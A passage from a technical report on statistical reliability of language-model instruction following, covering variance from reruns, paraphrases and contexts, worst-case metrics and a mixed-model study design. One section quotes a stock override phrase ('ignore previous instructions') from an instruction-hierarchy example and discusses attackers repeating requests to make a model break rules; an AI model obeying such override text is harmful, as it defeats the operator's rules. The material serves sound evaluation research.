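| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% (calculated here) |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The total behind these shares includes differences between models, but only the other three rows matter to someone who has already chosen a model. Within one model, run noise makes up 18% of the variance in originality and 69% of the variance in fluency (calculated here). An evaluator would conclude that prompts matter far more than reruns from originality alone, and the opposite from fluency alone.

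Part of the contrast between originality and fluency comes from averaging. A response's originality score is the mean over all its ideas, about 48 on average, which removes much of the random variation between ideas. Fluency is a single count, so it gets no such reduction. Compliance with a word limit is similar to fluency, because it also depends on how much text a model happens to produce.

The choice of prompts explains much of the rest. Five of the ten prompts used strategies such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or warning it against generic ideas. Four made minor changes to the baseline, including rephrasing it, reordering it and adding typing errors. Originality rose mainly under three of the strategic prompts, while the minor changes gave results similar to the baseline. The 36% therefore measures the effect of asking for originality in more or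 less persuasive ways. A study with only the baseline and the four minor changes would have found a much smaller prompt component.

None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, so the small share for fluency doesn't show that models ignore instructions about length. The prompt's effect on fluency was still statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that is easy to achieve with 12,000 responses. One of the minor changes banned titles and colons, a rule that a program could check, and 99.99% of the ideas contained no colon. Scores for compliance with that rule would have had almost no variance to divide.

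Haase and colleagues tested only one task, so they can't show whether a prompt that works for plastic bottles works for anything else. They also warn that their run component includes the effects of any changes in server load or the provider's software during data collection.

### What each design can separate

No published study appears to have crossed runs, paraphrases and contexts on instructions that a program can check, but several have crossed two of the three. Zhan and colleagues ran each wording of a word-count instruction three times but did not vary the context. The persona test in IFEval++ combined system prompts with all ten versions of each prompt but took only one response from each combination.

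*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) changed both the context and the presentation of instructions. It added other work, such as arithmetic problems or a summary, to 90 IFEval prompts. With five arithmetic problems added, Llama-3.3-70B's compliance fell from 88.9% to 70.4%. Compliance was 98.1% when a heading marked the formatting instruction as important and a reminder appeared at the end. But this version also dropped the original writing task, so the improvement can't be attributed to the heading and reminder alone. The three runs don't isolate sampling noise either, because each used a new selection of added tasks. Adding one arithmetic problem barely reduced compliance with word-count instructions, but this is weak evidence because there were only six prompts of each type.

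*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) also focuses on context. It varies four features of the files that hold a coding agent's standing instructions and tests whether a contradictory instruction in a second file reduces compliance.

Outside instruction following, Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, split the variance of numerical answers into three shares that add up to 1: what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and a residual for the model's own uncertainty. They paraphrased each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. They suggest that leaving out the residual approximates the result at temperature 0. This is doubtful for pass/fail scores, because greedy decoding can exaggerate the effect of wording.

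Measuring run noise and prompt effects in separate experiments creates further difficulties. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models questions from a survey of values. They measured run noise with ten random seeds under one system prompt, and prompt effects with one response under each of 30 system prompts. They added the two standard deviations and compared the sum with the spread between models. The combined noise exceeded that spread for 49 of 117 model-question pairs. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations instead of variances overstates the noise. For the commercial models tested at default temperatures, the prompt effects also contain run noise, which the sum counts twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had zero run noise because its settings were deterministic.

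The table compares these designs with those of the main studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Runs | Wording | Context | What the design leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, main test | One per prompt | Nested in original prompts | Distractors, nested in original prompts | Run noise with every change to the prompt |
| Dong and colleagues, reruns | Ten per prompt | Fixed | Fixed | Each instruction with its single wording |
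| Dong and colleagues, personas | One per combination | Nested in original prompts | Six system prompts, crossed with all prompts | Run noise with interactions |
| Zhan and colleagues | Three per prompt | Crossed with requests | Fixed | Each instruction with its single context |
| Romanou and colleagues | One per version | Several kinds of change, crossed with questions | Personas and padding, among the same changes | Run noise with the effect of the prompt |
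| Kelly and colleagues | Six per prompt | Nested in families | Fixed | Wording with content and difficulty |
| Haase and colleagues | 100 per prompt and model | Ten prompts, crossed with models | Fixed | Paraphrase with prompting strategy, on one task |
| Kunievsky and Evans | Part of the residual | Nested in intents | Fixed | Sampling with other sources of uncertainty |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Ten, under one system prompt only | Fixed questions | 30 system prompts, one response each | Run noise with context, for some models |
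| Mittal | Three, with new added tasks | Two templates | Added tasks, crossed with templates | Run noise with added tasks, and reminder with workload |
| Eliav | 20 per combination | Fixed apart from format | Number and placement of rules, crossed | Possibly run noise with the choice of rules |
| Laban and Hayashi | Ten per condition | Varies with the simulated user | Three conditions, crossed with requests | Sampling with user behaviour and conversation path |
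| Wang | Repeated per question | Fixed | Fixed | Question with wording and context |
| Messing, safety test | Eight judgments per combination | Judging prompt only | Fixed | The tested model's run noise with differences between items |

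## When a changed prompt is still the same instruction

Several of the designs compared above mix changes of wording with changes of content. IFEval++, for example, groups rephrased prompts with prompts whose word limits have been changed. Whether the resulting variation is measurement error depends on which prompts count as versions of one instruction, and researchers disagree about that.

On the strict view, two prompts are interchangeable only if they have the same meaning and scoring rule. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. Kishore considers a rewording that adds a criterion to be a different measuring instrument. On the broad view, a dependable assistant should handle every near variant of a request, because people don't ask for exactly the same thing each time. Dong and colleagues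 ask, "Shouldn't a reliable LLM tackle them all?" after showing how much small edits to a word limit affected compliance.

### A synonym, a new number and an extra requirement

On both views, if replacing a word with a true synonym changes compliance, the change is error. But true synonyms are harder to find than they seem. A summary of exactly 100 words satisfies "at most 100 words" but not "under 100 words". In *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), two language models paraphrased sentences according to set rules, and people judged the results. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on synonym substitutions was only 0.16 for one model's paraphrases and 0.23 for the other's, compared with 0.92 and 0.76 for changes of preposition. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural, not about its meaning.

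The strict and broad views disagree about whether changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" leaves the instruction the same. On the strict view it doesn't, because a 605-word response satisfies only the second limit. Supporters of the broad view can reply that every response within 600 words is also within 610, so if a model meets the first limit but fails the second, greater difficulty can't be the reason. Either the number itself affected the model or the difference is sampling noise, and rerunning both prompts would show which.

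The choice between the views can change the reliability figure for the same set of responses. In the invented example used throughout, the variance between instructions is 0.060 and a single call has a generalizability coefficient of 0.41. Suppose that 0.015 of the 0.060 comes from the particular numbers in the instructions. An evaluator who takes the broad view wants to know how well the model handles word limits in general, and so counts this 0.015 as error. The coefficient then falls to 0.045/0.148, or 0.30. Reporting the 0.015 as a separate component would let readers calculate the coefficient under either view.

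Adding another constraint to a prompt with a 100-word limit changes the limit's context but leaves its wording, meaning and scoring the same. Whether a drop in compliance with the limit then counts as unreliability depends on whether the addition makes the limit harder to meet. Asking for a blank line between paragraphs doesn't make it harder. Asking for all eight of a report's recommendations does, because mentioning them is possible within 100 words but uses up much of the space, so some of the drop would reflect a harder task.

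Instructions can be logically compatible and still interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that adding instructions to a prompt lowers compliance mainly because particular pairs interfere with each other, and that the same pairs do so repeatedly. This interference comes from the interaction between instruction and context.

### When the model should stop complying

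Sometimes a change in context makes it right for the model to disobey the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. In one example, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that must give hints instead of solutions. When a student tells it to ignore previous instructions and solve the problem, the correct response is a hint.

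The same can happen with instructions that a program can check. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reproduces a test case in which the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for at least three. Suppose a model always includes the commas under two ordinary system prompts and never does under the one that forbids them. Its compliance with the user's instruction is 67%, with a variance of 0.22 that comes entirely from context (calculated here). A model that ignored the ban would score 100% with no variance, so the worse model would look more reliable. If responses are instead scored on whether they obey the instruction with the highest authority, the first model gets 100% with no variance.

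Evaluators must change the scoring rule when they change the context. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates whether a model satisfies an instruction from which instruction should prevail. In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), only a response that complies with the system prompt counts as correct in a conflict, and the study also reports how often models obey the user, refuse or attempt a mixture. A model that obeys the system prompt on seven runs out of ten is still unreliable, but an evaluator can see this only if the scoring rule counts the other three runs as failures. Model judges may not apply such a rule, since *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that they tend to prefer responses that follow the user and violate the system prompt.

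Most changes of context give a model no such reason to disobey. Adding a persona or today's date to a prompt doesn't cancel a word limit, so if the model then follows the limit less often, it is being unreliable. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training models to be self-consistent, also lists prompt length and irrelevant details about the user's background as things that shouldn't matter.

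If an operator asks for thorough answers and a user asks for at most 100 words, it is not obvious which instruction should take priority, because OpenAI tells its models to respect the implied intent of higher-ranking instructions as well as their letter. A later message from the user can also replace an earlier one. Someone who asks for 100 words and then for full detail may have withdrawn the limit. Evaluators should decide on the correct response before they run the test, and report a case separately if reviewers can't agree on it. They should also state whose ranking of instructions they are using. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models don't yet fully follow the specification, so evaluators can use it to define correct behaviour but not to predict what the models will do.

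### Testing whether wordings are exchangeable

Treating wordings as a random facet requires them to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels would not change the evaluator's expectations about the scores. The scores may differ, as long as the evaluator has no reason in advance to expect a particular wording to do better. If awkward phrasings are likely to do worse than plain ones, the evaluator can treat the wordings within each group as exchangeable.

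Messing's framework sets strict conditions for exchangeability, but it also counts different agent harnesses as prompt variants. A harness is the software that sets an agent's system prompt, tools and working loop. Counting harnesses as variants is too broad for instruction following, because a new system prompt can change which response is correct.

The simplest check is to have people review the paraphrases. Kishore recommends fixing the rubric first, then having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before any data collection. Paraphrases that alter the rubric inflate the error, and using nearly identical ones understates it. Listing what a paraphrase may not do also helps. For *AlienBench* (2026), which tests models' originality in imagining an alien creature, the researchers wrote the alternative prompts by hand. They avoided "extraterrestrial" because it makes the request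 for something strange explicit, and "animal" because it narrows the choice.

Automatic measures of similarity are a weaker check. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to model judges and compared the versions using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. Similarity averaged 0.93, where 1 means identical. Yet for prompts with similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, agreement between the judgments ranged from 0 to 0.7. One example suggests why. In one version the judge was asked whether a reply is understandable, and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a difficult reply can be understandable without being easy. Annotators who rated whether pairs of prompts set the same task gave an average of 76 out of 100, which also leaves room for differences in meaning.

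Subasic and colleagues then had ten people judge under the same reworded instructions. Their agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. The five models averaged 0.34 to 0.47 under the reworded instructions and reached 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Differences in meaning between the rewordings should affect people too, so those differences probably explain only part of the models' inconsistency.

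When compliance can be checked, reviewers can test more directly whether different wordings give the same instruction. Each reviewer sees only one wording and none of the model's results, then marks the same set of prepared responses as compliant or not. The most useful responses are close to the limit. For a 100-word limit, these could include summaries of 99, 100 and 101 words, or a 98-word summary with a four-word title. Each wording needs several reviewers. If marks differ more between wordings than among reviewers of the same wording, the wordings don't share a scoring rule. The evaluator has to finish this before looking at any scores, because discarding wordings that a model handled badly would remove the effect under study.

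### Who writes the paraphrases

A set of paraphrases can pass every validity check and still poorly represent how users write. Chataigner and colleagues found that paraphrases written by models without specific rules had a different distribution from real users' wording. A model is likely to state a requirement fully and politely, while a user might write "short pls, 100 words". A validity check might reject that request because it could mean about 100 words or at most 100.

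Real requests are less detailed and less formal than benchmark prompts. *RealSWE* (2026) classed 88% of real requests to coding agents as sparse, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7% of prompts in two standard benchmarks. Most of the real requests were also informal, while most of the benchmark prompts were formal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with customers played by language models. The simulated customers were wordier, more uniformly polite and quicker to volunteer information. Volunteering information changes the content of a request, so phrasing alone does not explain the gap of up to 14 percentage points. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one simulator with another changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage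 points.

Averaging over an uncontrolled mixture of paraphrases can also hide effects that cancel out. When Chataigner and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions about social bias, formal wording raised its accuracy by 1.9% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, while the average over five kinds of paraphrase fell by only 0.1%. The model is small and old, but evaluators can avoid this problem with any model by deliberately sampling several kinds of wording and reporting the result for each kind as well as the average.

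### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists met a similar problem when they chose words for experiments. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, using a thought experiment from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One researcher picks a few of each at random, tests many people and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. Another researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results would hold up with new participants tested on the same words, because each reflects a real difference between those words, but neither would generalise to other nouns and verbs.

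More runs can't correct for an unlucky choice of wording, just as more participants in a language experiment can't correct for an unlucky choice of words. In the invented example, wording has a variance of 0.020. If an evaluator compares two instructions that the model follows equally well, using one wording of each, wording alone gives the difference between them a standard deviation of 20 points, even with unlimited runs. Using five wordings of each reduces it to 9 points (both figures calculated here). In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that significance tests that ignore this kind of variation could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases.

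Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, demonstrated the fallacy using GPT-4. They asked the model how many times "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, putting either the question or the list first. Each percentage in the table comes from 500 newly generated lists.

| List length | Question first | List first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% |
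| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20 items with the question first, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points, yet the other wording scored 28 points higher. The usual margin covers only the choice of lists, so Ball and colleagues call it a lower bound. Testing both wordings shows that scores vary with wording, but two wordings are too few to estimate by how much. If we treat them as random draws from all acceptable wordings, the 95% interval for the average score is 62% plus or minus 178 points, which covers every possible score (calculated here).

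GPT-4 is now several generations old, and counting may be an especially hard task for language models. The prompts differed in the position of the list as well as in phrasing. These limitations don't affect the statistical argument. Ball and colleagues also replaced the fruit with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and accuracy on 20 items fell from 48% to 30%. They conclude that intuitions about people are a poor guide to which changes won't affect a model's performance. Reviewers can therefore establish that two prompts deserve the same answer, but testing is needed to find out whether a model treats them alike.

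### Random or fixed contexts

Clark's argument applies equally to a benchmark that uses one default system prompt and reports the result as a general ability. To generalise beyond that prompt, an evaluator has to treat context as a random facet, which makes sense only if the correct response is the same in every context. The correct response usually stays the same across personas, harmless documents and styles of system prompt.

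Evaluators should fix the contexts and report a result for each when only a few are of interest or when they form a scale. The number of rules, the length of a document and the number of turns are better shown as a curve than treated as random draws. Messing treats temperature this way, comparing it to a dose. Averages over very different contexts can also be meaningless. In Laban and Hayashi's test of software commands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95% on complete requests and 33% on gradual ones. The average of 64% describes neither, and would be useful only to someone whose users divided equally between the two.

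An evaluator can combine the two treatments by fixing the broad classes of context, such as single messages, long documents and conversations, and sampling contexts at random within each. System prompts that override the user need their own class and scoring rule.

Data on how often people actually use each wording, and in what contexts, could settle much of this. The largest public collection of natural conversations, WildChat, has 1,039,785 transcripts, but according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) they date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model labelled more than 75% of 500 sampled WildChat queries as underspecified. Reviewers couldn't write an answer key for many such requests.

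People's edits to their own prompts may be more informative, since they show what someone changes while still wanting the same thing. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traced such edits in requests for stories and found that 94.2% of the edited prompts had their earlier version in a different conversation, so a search within single conversations would miss nearly all of them. But edits are a biased sample, because people who are satisfied with a response have less reason to rephrase. Companies also keep most logs private, so it is hard to tell how typical the public ones are.

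The most useful dataset would record the instruction's wording, the full context including the operator's system prompt, and whether the user accepted the response. It could show whether people who ask for at most 600 words accept 605. Someone filling in a form with a fixed 600-word limit would not, so for that person a 605-word response should count as a failure.

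## Average reliability and worst-case reliability for pass/fail scores

Researchers who agree on which prompts express the same instruction can still disagree about how to summarise the scores. Some report average compliance, some a reliability coefficient such as the intraclass correlation (ICC), and some the chance that a model complies every time.

Two hypothetical models show how much these figures can differ. Model D has a 95% chance of following each instruction on each run. Model E always follows 95% of the instructions and never follows the other 5%.

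| Figure (calculated here) | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 95% | 95% |
| ICC between instructions | 0 | 1 |
| Two runs of one prompt disagree | 9.5% | 0% |
| pass^10 (ten runs all comply) | 60% | 95% |
| At least one of two runs complies | 99.75% | 95% |
| Compliance with the worst instruction | 95% | 0% |

The models have the same average score, so the average shows none of the differences between them. D's ICC of 0 means only that D is equally likely to pass each instruction, not that it performs badly. E scores higher on pass^10, but this doesn't show that E fails the same instructions on every attempt.

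If someone sends the same prompt every morning for ten days, the chance that all ten responses comply is 60% with D and 95% with E. Rabanser and colleagues warn that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, so D's occasional failures may also do damage beyond the failed request. But if someone sends ten different instructions, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60% with either model, so average compliance is the only measure they need.

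A developer mainly needs to know which kind of failure to fix, and can find out by rerunning only the instructions that failed. One run of 100 instructions produces about five failures from either model. When those five are rerun, E will fail them all again, while D will probably pass at least four.

A safety evaluator has to consider people who try repeatedly. Suppose the instructions are rules such as never revealing a customer's address. With D, someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting the model to break any given rule, and someone who asks 100 times has a 99% chance. With E, 5% of the rules fail at the first attempt and the rest never do. The useful measure is pass^k, with k set to the number of attempts an attacker could make. Even if 100 independent attempts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence (calculated here).

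Real systems lie between these extremes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times in each of 432 configurations, which differed in the information, time and model available to it. On an astronomy test, the agent finished within its time limit in 95.3% of runs. If every configuration had been equally likely to finish, 79% would have finished all five runs. If each had always or never finished, 95% would have. In fact, 82% did, which is close to D's pattern and implies an ICC of about 0.1 (calculated here with the beta distribution used earlier for IFEval++).

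On the correctness tests that Wang analysed, pass rates varied more between questions, roughly following a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the average pass rate. That implies an ICC of 0.5 at any average, and a pass^10 of 86% for a model that averages 95% (calculated here).

### Why coefficients fall when scores are alike

Psychologists call D's problem the reliability paradox. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) had students repeat standard laboratory tasks after three weeks. In one of these, the flanker task, people indicate which way a central arrow points while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. Opposing arrows slow people down, and this effect is easy to reproduce. But in the first group of students, the size of the slowdown had an ICC of only 0.40, compared with 0.74 for reaction times with matching arrows.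 The slowdown had the smaller measurement error (15 milliseconds against 24), but its ICC was lower because people differ little in how much they slow down. This similarity between people also helps make the effect easy to reproduce.

*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) traces the confusion to two meanings of "reliability". Absolute reliability is the size of the measurement error, and relative reliability compares that error with the differences between people. This distinction differs from the one between absolute and relative error in generalizability theory. D has modest run-to-run error but no relative reliability, and the error still makes any comparison between D's average and another model's less precise. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* makes a similar point against studies that dismiss poor reliability as irrelevant when comparing groups.

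Confusing the two meanings can reverse a conclusion about language models. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the ICC beside accuracy and trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. They ran models with web search 64 times per question on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve tools. The table shows two of these models, both now old, with the run variance and rate of disagreement calculated here from the published figures.

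| Test | Model | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | Two runs disagree | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 13% | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 18% | 0.50 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 9% | 0.30 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 19% | 0.63 |

On the hardest GAIA tasks, GPT-5's results changed between runs about twice as often as GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o failed almost every time. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret GPT-5's ICC, which was twice GPT-4o's, as a dramatic gain in consistency. On FRAMES, GPT-5 also varied more from run to run, but about two-thirds of the fall in its ICC came from smaller differences between questions. Their rule would also reject an improvement from 95% to 99% on every question, because the ICC would be 0 before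 and after.

As the opening section explained, reliability also falls when the models on a leaderboard score nearly alike. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for reliability at a particular level of ability θ:

ρ(θ) = 1 − 1 / (I(θ)σ²)

Here I(θ) is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the questions, and σ² is the variance of the models' abilities, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing). With 500 equally hard prompts and σ² = 1, reliability is 0.99 for a model that passes half of them and 0.93 for one that passes 97%. If σ² is 0.1, so that most models near 97% score between about 96% and 98%, reliability at 97% falls to 0.31 (calculated here). On a benchmark as long as IFEval, the similarity of the leading models therefore lowers reliability more than their closeness to a perfect score does.

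Psychologists have responded by redesigning their tasks. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, modified versions measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. Evaluators of language models can similarly use harder instructions, such as those in IFBench, but the results then don't apply to the easier ones.

### Variance shares depend on the average pass rate

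The total variance of pass/fail scores, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.03 as average compliance p rises from 50% to 97%, but its components shrink at different rates. Near 100% compliance, a small change in log-odds changes the pass rate by about p(1 − p) times as much. The variance between instructions therefore shrinks roughly with the square of p(1 − p), faster than run noise, which shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p).

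Evaluators can estimate the components with a mixed model, a regression that treats instructions as a random sample. A linear mixed model adds each instruction's effect to the pass rate, while a logistic mixed model adds it to the log-odds. In the invented example below, half of the instructions are always 2 log-odds units easier than the other half, so their odds of compliance are 7.4 times as high.

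| Average compliance | Easier half | Harder half | Instruction share, linear | Instruction share, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| 84% | 95% | 73% | 9% | 23% |
| 97% | 99.3% | 95.3% | 1.6% | 23% |

The linear share measures how much of the variation in observed passes and failures comes from the instruction. At an average pass rate of 97%, very little does, because both halves nearly always succeed. The logistic share measures how strongly the instruction affects the odds of passing, so it allows a fairer comparison between models with different average pass rates.

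The choice of scale can create an interaction. Suppose a system prompt halves the odds of compliance with every instruction. An instruction that the model followed 50% of the time drops to 33%, while one followed 99% of the time drops to 98%. These unequal drops appear as an interaction between context and instruction in a linear model, but as a uniform effect of context in a logistic model.

The logistic model fixes the variance of run noise at π²/3, or about 3.29, which partly explains why the judges' share rose from 44% to 87% in Messing's study. Stanford AIMS Lab's log-odds coefficient omits this term, which would raise the instruction share in the example from 23% to 100%. Instructions that a model always or never follows, like all of E's, have infinite log-odds, so the estimate depends on the distribution the evaluator assumes. Linear components are better for predicting compliance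 rates or planning the number of runs, while logistic components are better for checking whether a change of wording affects one model's odds more than another's.

### A minimum falls as evaluators try more prompts

Some evaluators care more about the worst result a user might get than about variance. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, proposed scoring a model by its worst result across paraphrases of each request. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases per request, which people then checked and revised. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with its own, and the response's score was the estimated chance that it would beat GPT-4 Turbo's.

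The argument for reporting the worst-case score is that nobody can identify the bad wordings beforehand. Different models ranked the wordings differently, and four models did little better than chance at choosing which of two prompts would work better for them. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2 over all wordings, but its worst score depended on how many wordings Cao and colleagues included.

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
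|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 15.4 | 11.2 | 9.4 |

They consider ten paraphrases enough because the decline slows, but going from four wordings to eight still lowered the score by 4.2 points. Adding more paraphrases can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

With pass/fail scores, the minimum is 1 only if every response passes, so the average minimum over k prompts is reliable@k. Model D would score 77% with five wordings, 60% with ten and 36% with twenty, although wording has no effect on it. A weaker model with a 93% chance on every prompt would score 80% with three wordings, and so look better than D with five (all calculated here). Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same k and the same number of runs per wording. A low percentile of compliance across wordings, such as the 5th percentile that PromptEval can estimate, avoids this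 problem because extra wordings make the estimate more precise without systematically lowering it.

### Unreliable regions behind a good overall figure

Averages and coefficients can both hide a group of instructions that a model handles badly. Suppose Model F, also invented, always follows 90 of 100 instructions, and the other ten are word limits that it follows half the time. Its average is 95%, its ICC is 0.47 and its pass^10 is 90%. These figures look much like the ordinary pattern in Wang's data, but pass^10 for the word limits alone is 0.1% (calculated here).

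Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, offers a way to look for such regions, which is to estimate dependability separately for different kinds of response. Gui had 24 versions of an automated scoring system mark two essays by each of 300 learners of English. The dependability coefficient for learners was 0.76. Gui then divided the essays into three groups by the unpredictability of their vocabulary and calculated the coefficient for essays within each group. It was 0.88, 0.87 and 0.84, lowest for the least predictable essays. (The overall figure is lower than all three because it also counts differences between a learner's two essays as error.)

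The decline is small, and in one alternative grouping its 95% confidence interval just included zero. But it still raised the number of versions of the scoring system needed to reach a dependability of 0.80, from 12 for each of the first two groups to 16 for the third. Average error against human marks was almost identical in all three groups, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

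The method showed a larger weakness when Gui applied it to 78 candidates from the following year's examination. The generalizability coefficient, which measures the reliability of rankings, stayed at 0.77, but dependability fell from 0.76 to 0.53 because the versions shifted their marks by different amounts on the new questions. Similarly, an evaluator who tests instructions under familiar system prompts could find a stable ranking but misjudge compliance levels under new ones.

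For instruction following, the obvious groups are types of requirement, since Dong and colleagues found a much larger gap between average and all-prompt compliance for word counts than for titles. Evaluators should report several figures for each type:

- average compliance, with its standard error
- the variance between instructions and between runs, along with the ICC and the scale used
- pass^k or reliable@k, with the numbers of wordings, contexts and runs

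For pass/fail scores, evaluators can calculate both variances from the average and a linear ICC, but they can't calculate pass^k from these alone because it also depends on how the failures are distributed. When a type has too few instructions for a stable coefficient, evaluators can instead report how many instructions the model followed on every run, on only some runs and on none.

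## A study design that separates the sources

A study could determine how much each source contributes with only 2,400 calls per model, using 100 instructions, four wordings of each, three contexts and two runs. The projections below without a citation were calculated for this report from the invented variance components used throughout, so they show how the design behaves but are not evidence about any real model.

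### Six steps

Before collecting data, the evaluator writes down the design and the planned analysis, and tests the software on a few spare instructions. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises starting with small runs and adjusting prompts only on items that are not used for the final results.

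1. **Sample the instructions.** The evaluator lists the types of requirement that matter, such as word limits, formats and forbidden words, and draws instructions from each. With only one instruction, a context's general effect (c) would be indistinguishable from its effect on that particular instruction (ic).
2. **Write four wordings of each instruction.** Reviewers confirm that the wordings share a scoring rule before anyone sees a score. With one wording each, differences between instructions (i) would include the luck of the phrasing (w:i).
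3. **Put every wording in the same three contexts.** The contexts should be ones in which the correct response stays the same. With a single context, how well a model follows an instruction in general (i) would merge with how well it does so in that context (ic). If every instruction had contexts of its own, c and ic would merge instead.
4. **Run every cell at least twice.** Without a second run, a wording that fails only in one context (wc:i) looks the same as an unlucky draw (r:iwc). The calls should go out in random order, because if all those for one context went first, a change at the provider would look like a context effect.
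5. **Repeat a subset on a later date.** Data from a single day can't separate an instruction's lasting difficulty from its difficulty on that day (the interaction of instruction and date). Repeating 20 instructions in full takes 480 calls, and sampling noise alone gives the change in their average a standard error of 1.4 points.
6. **Rescore stored responses.** If a model judge scores each response only once, its noise merges with the tested model's, so it should judge a few hundred stored responses again. If a program does the scoring, people should label a sample instead.

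The fifth step is necessary even when the model version is fixed. Żatuchin (2026) points out that providers can change batching, numerical precision, safety filters or routing under an unchanged version name. *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin's protocol for repeated queries about brands, therefore compares the whole distribution of scores between periods as well as the average.

### The mixed model

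The analysis is a regression with one random effect for each source. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R that both Messing and Kishore use, the formula for one model is

```
score ~ 1 + (1 | instruction) + (1 | instruction:wording)
          + (1 | context) + (1 | instruction:context)
          + (1 | instruction:wording:context)
```

The 1 stands for the overall average, and each term in brackets adds a variance component. Runs have no term because their variance is the residual. Wording has no separate term because wordings are nested within instructions. If a judge scored every response twice, a further term for the individual response would capture the model's run noise, and the residual would then be the judge's noise.

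For several models given the same prompts, the formula becomes

```
score ~ model + (1 | instruction) + (1 | instruction:wording)
          + (1 | context) + (1 | instruction:context)
          + (1 | instruction:wording:context)
          + (1 | model:instruction) + (1 | model:context)
          + (1 | model:instruction:wording)
          + (1 | model:instruction:context)
          + (1 | model:instruction:wording:context)
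```

Only the random effects that include "model" can change how the models rank. "Model" itself is a fixed effect here, which suits an evaluator who chose particular models to compare. To estimate how reliably the test ranks models in general, the evaluator would replace the fixed effect with a random one, (1 | model), and would need many more than three or four models.

This formula assumes that every model has the same run noise, which can't be right if one complies 80% of the time and another 99%. It is therefore worth fitting the one-model formula to each model as well.

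### Three ways to estimate the components

Analysis of variance is the oldest method and the easiest to follow. For each source, it computes a mean square by dividing a sum of squared deviations by its degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons behind it). The expected value of each mean square is a sum of variance components, so subtracting one mean square from another isolates the component of interest. The table gives the expected values for the 2,400-call design.

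| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | How to recover the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| r:iwc | 1,200 | 0.045 | The mean square itself |
| wc:i | 600 | 0.061 | (0.061 − 0.045) / 2 = 0.008 |
| ic | 198 | 0.181 | (0.181 − 0.061) / 8 = 0.015 |
| w:i | 300 | 0.181 | (0.181 − 0.061) / 6 = 0.020 |
| c | 2 | 1.781 | (1.781 − 0.181) / 800 = 0.002 |
| i | 99 | 1.741 | (1.741 − 0.181 − 0.181 + 0.061) / 24 = 0.060 |

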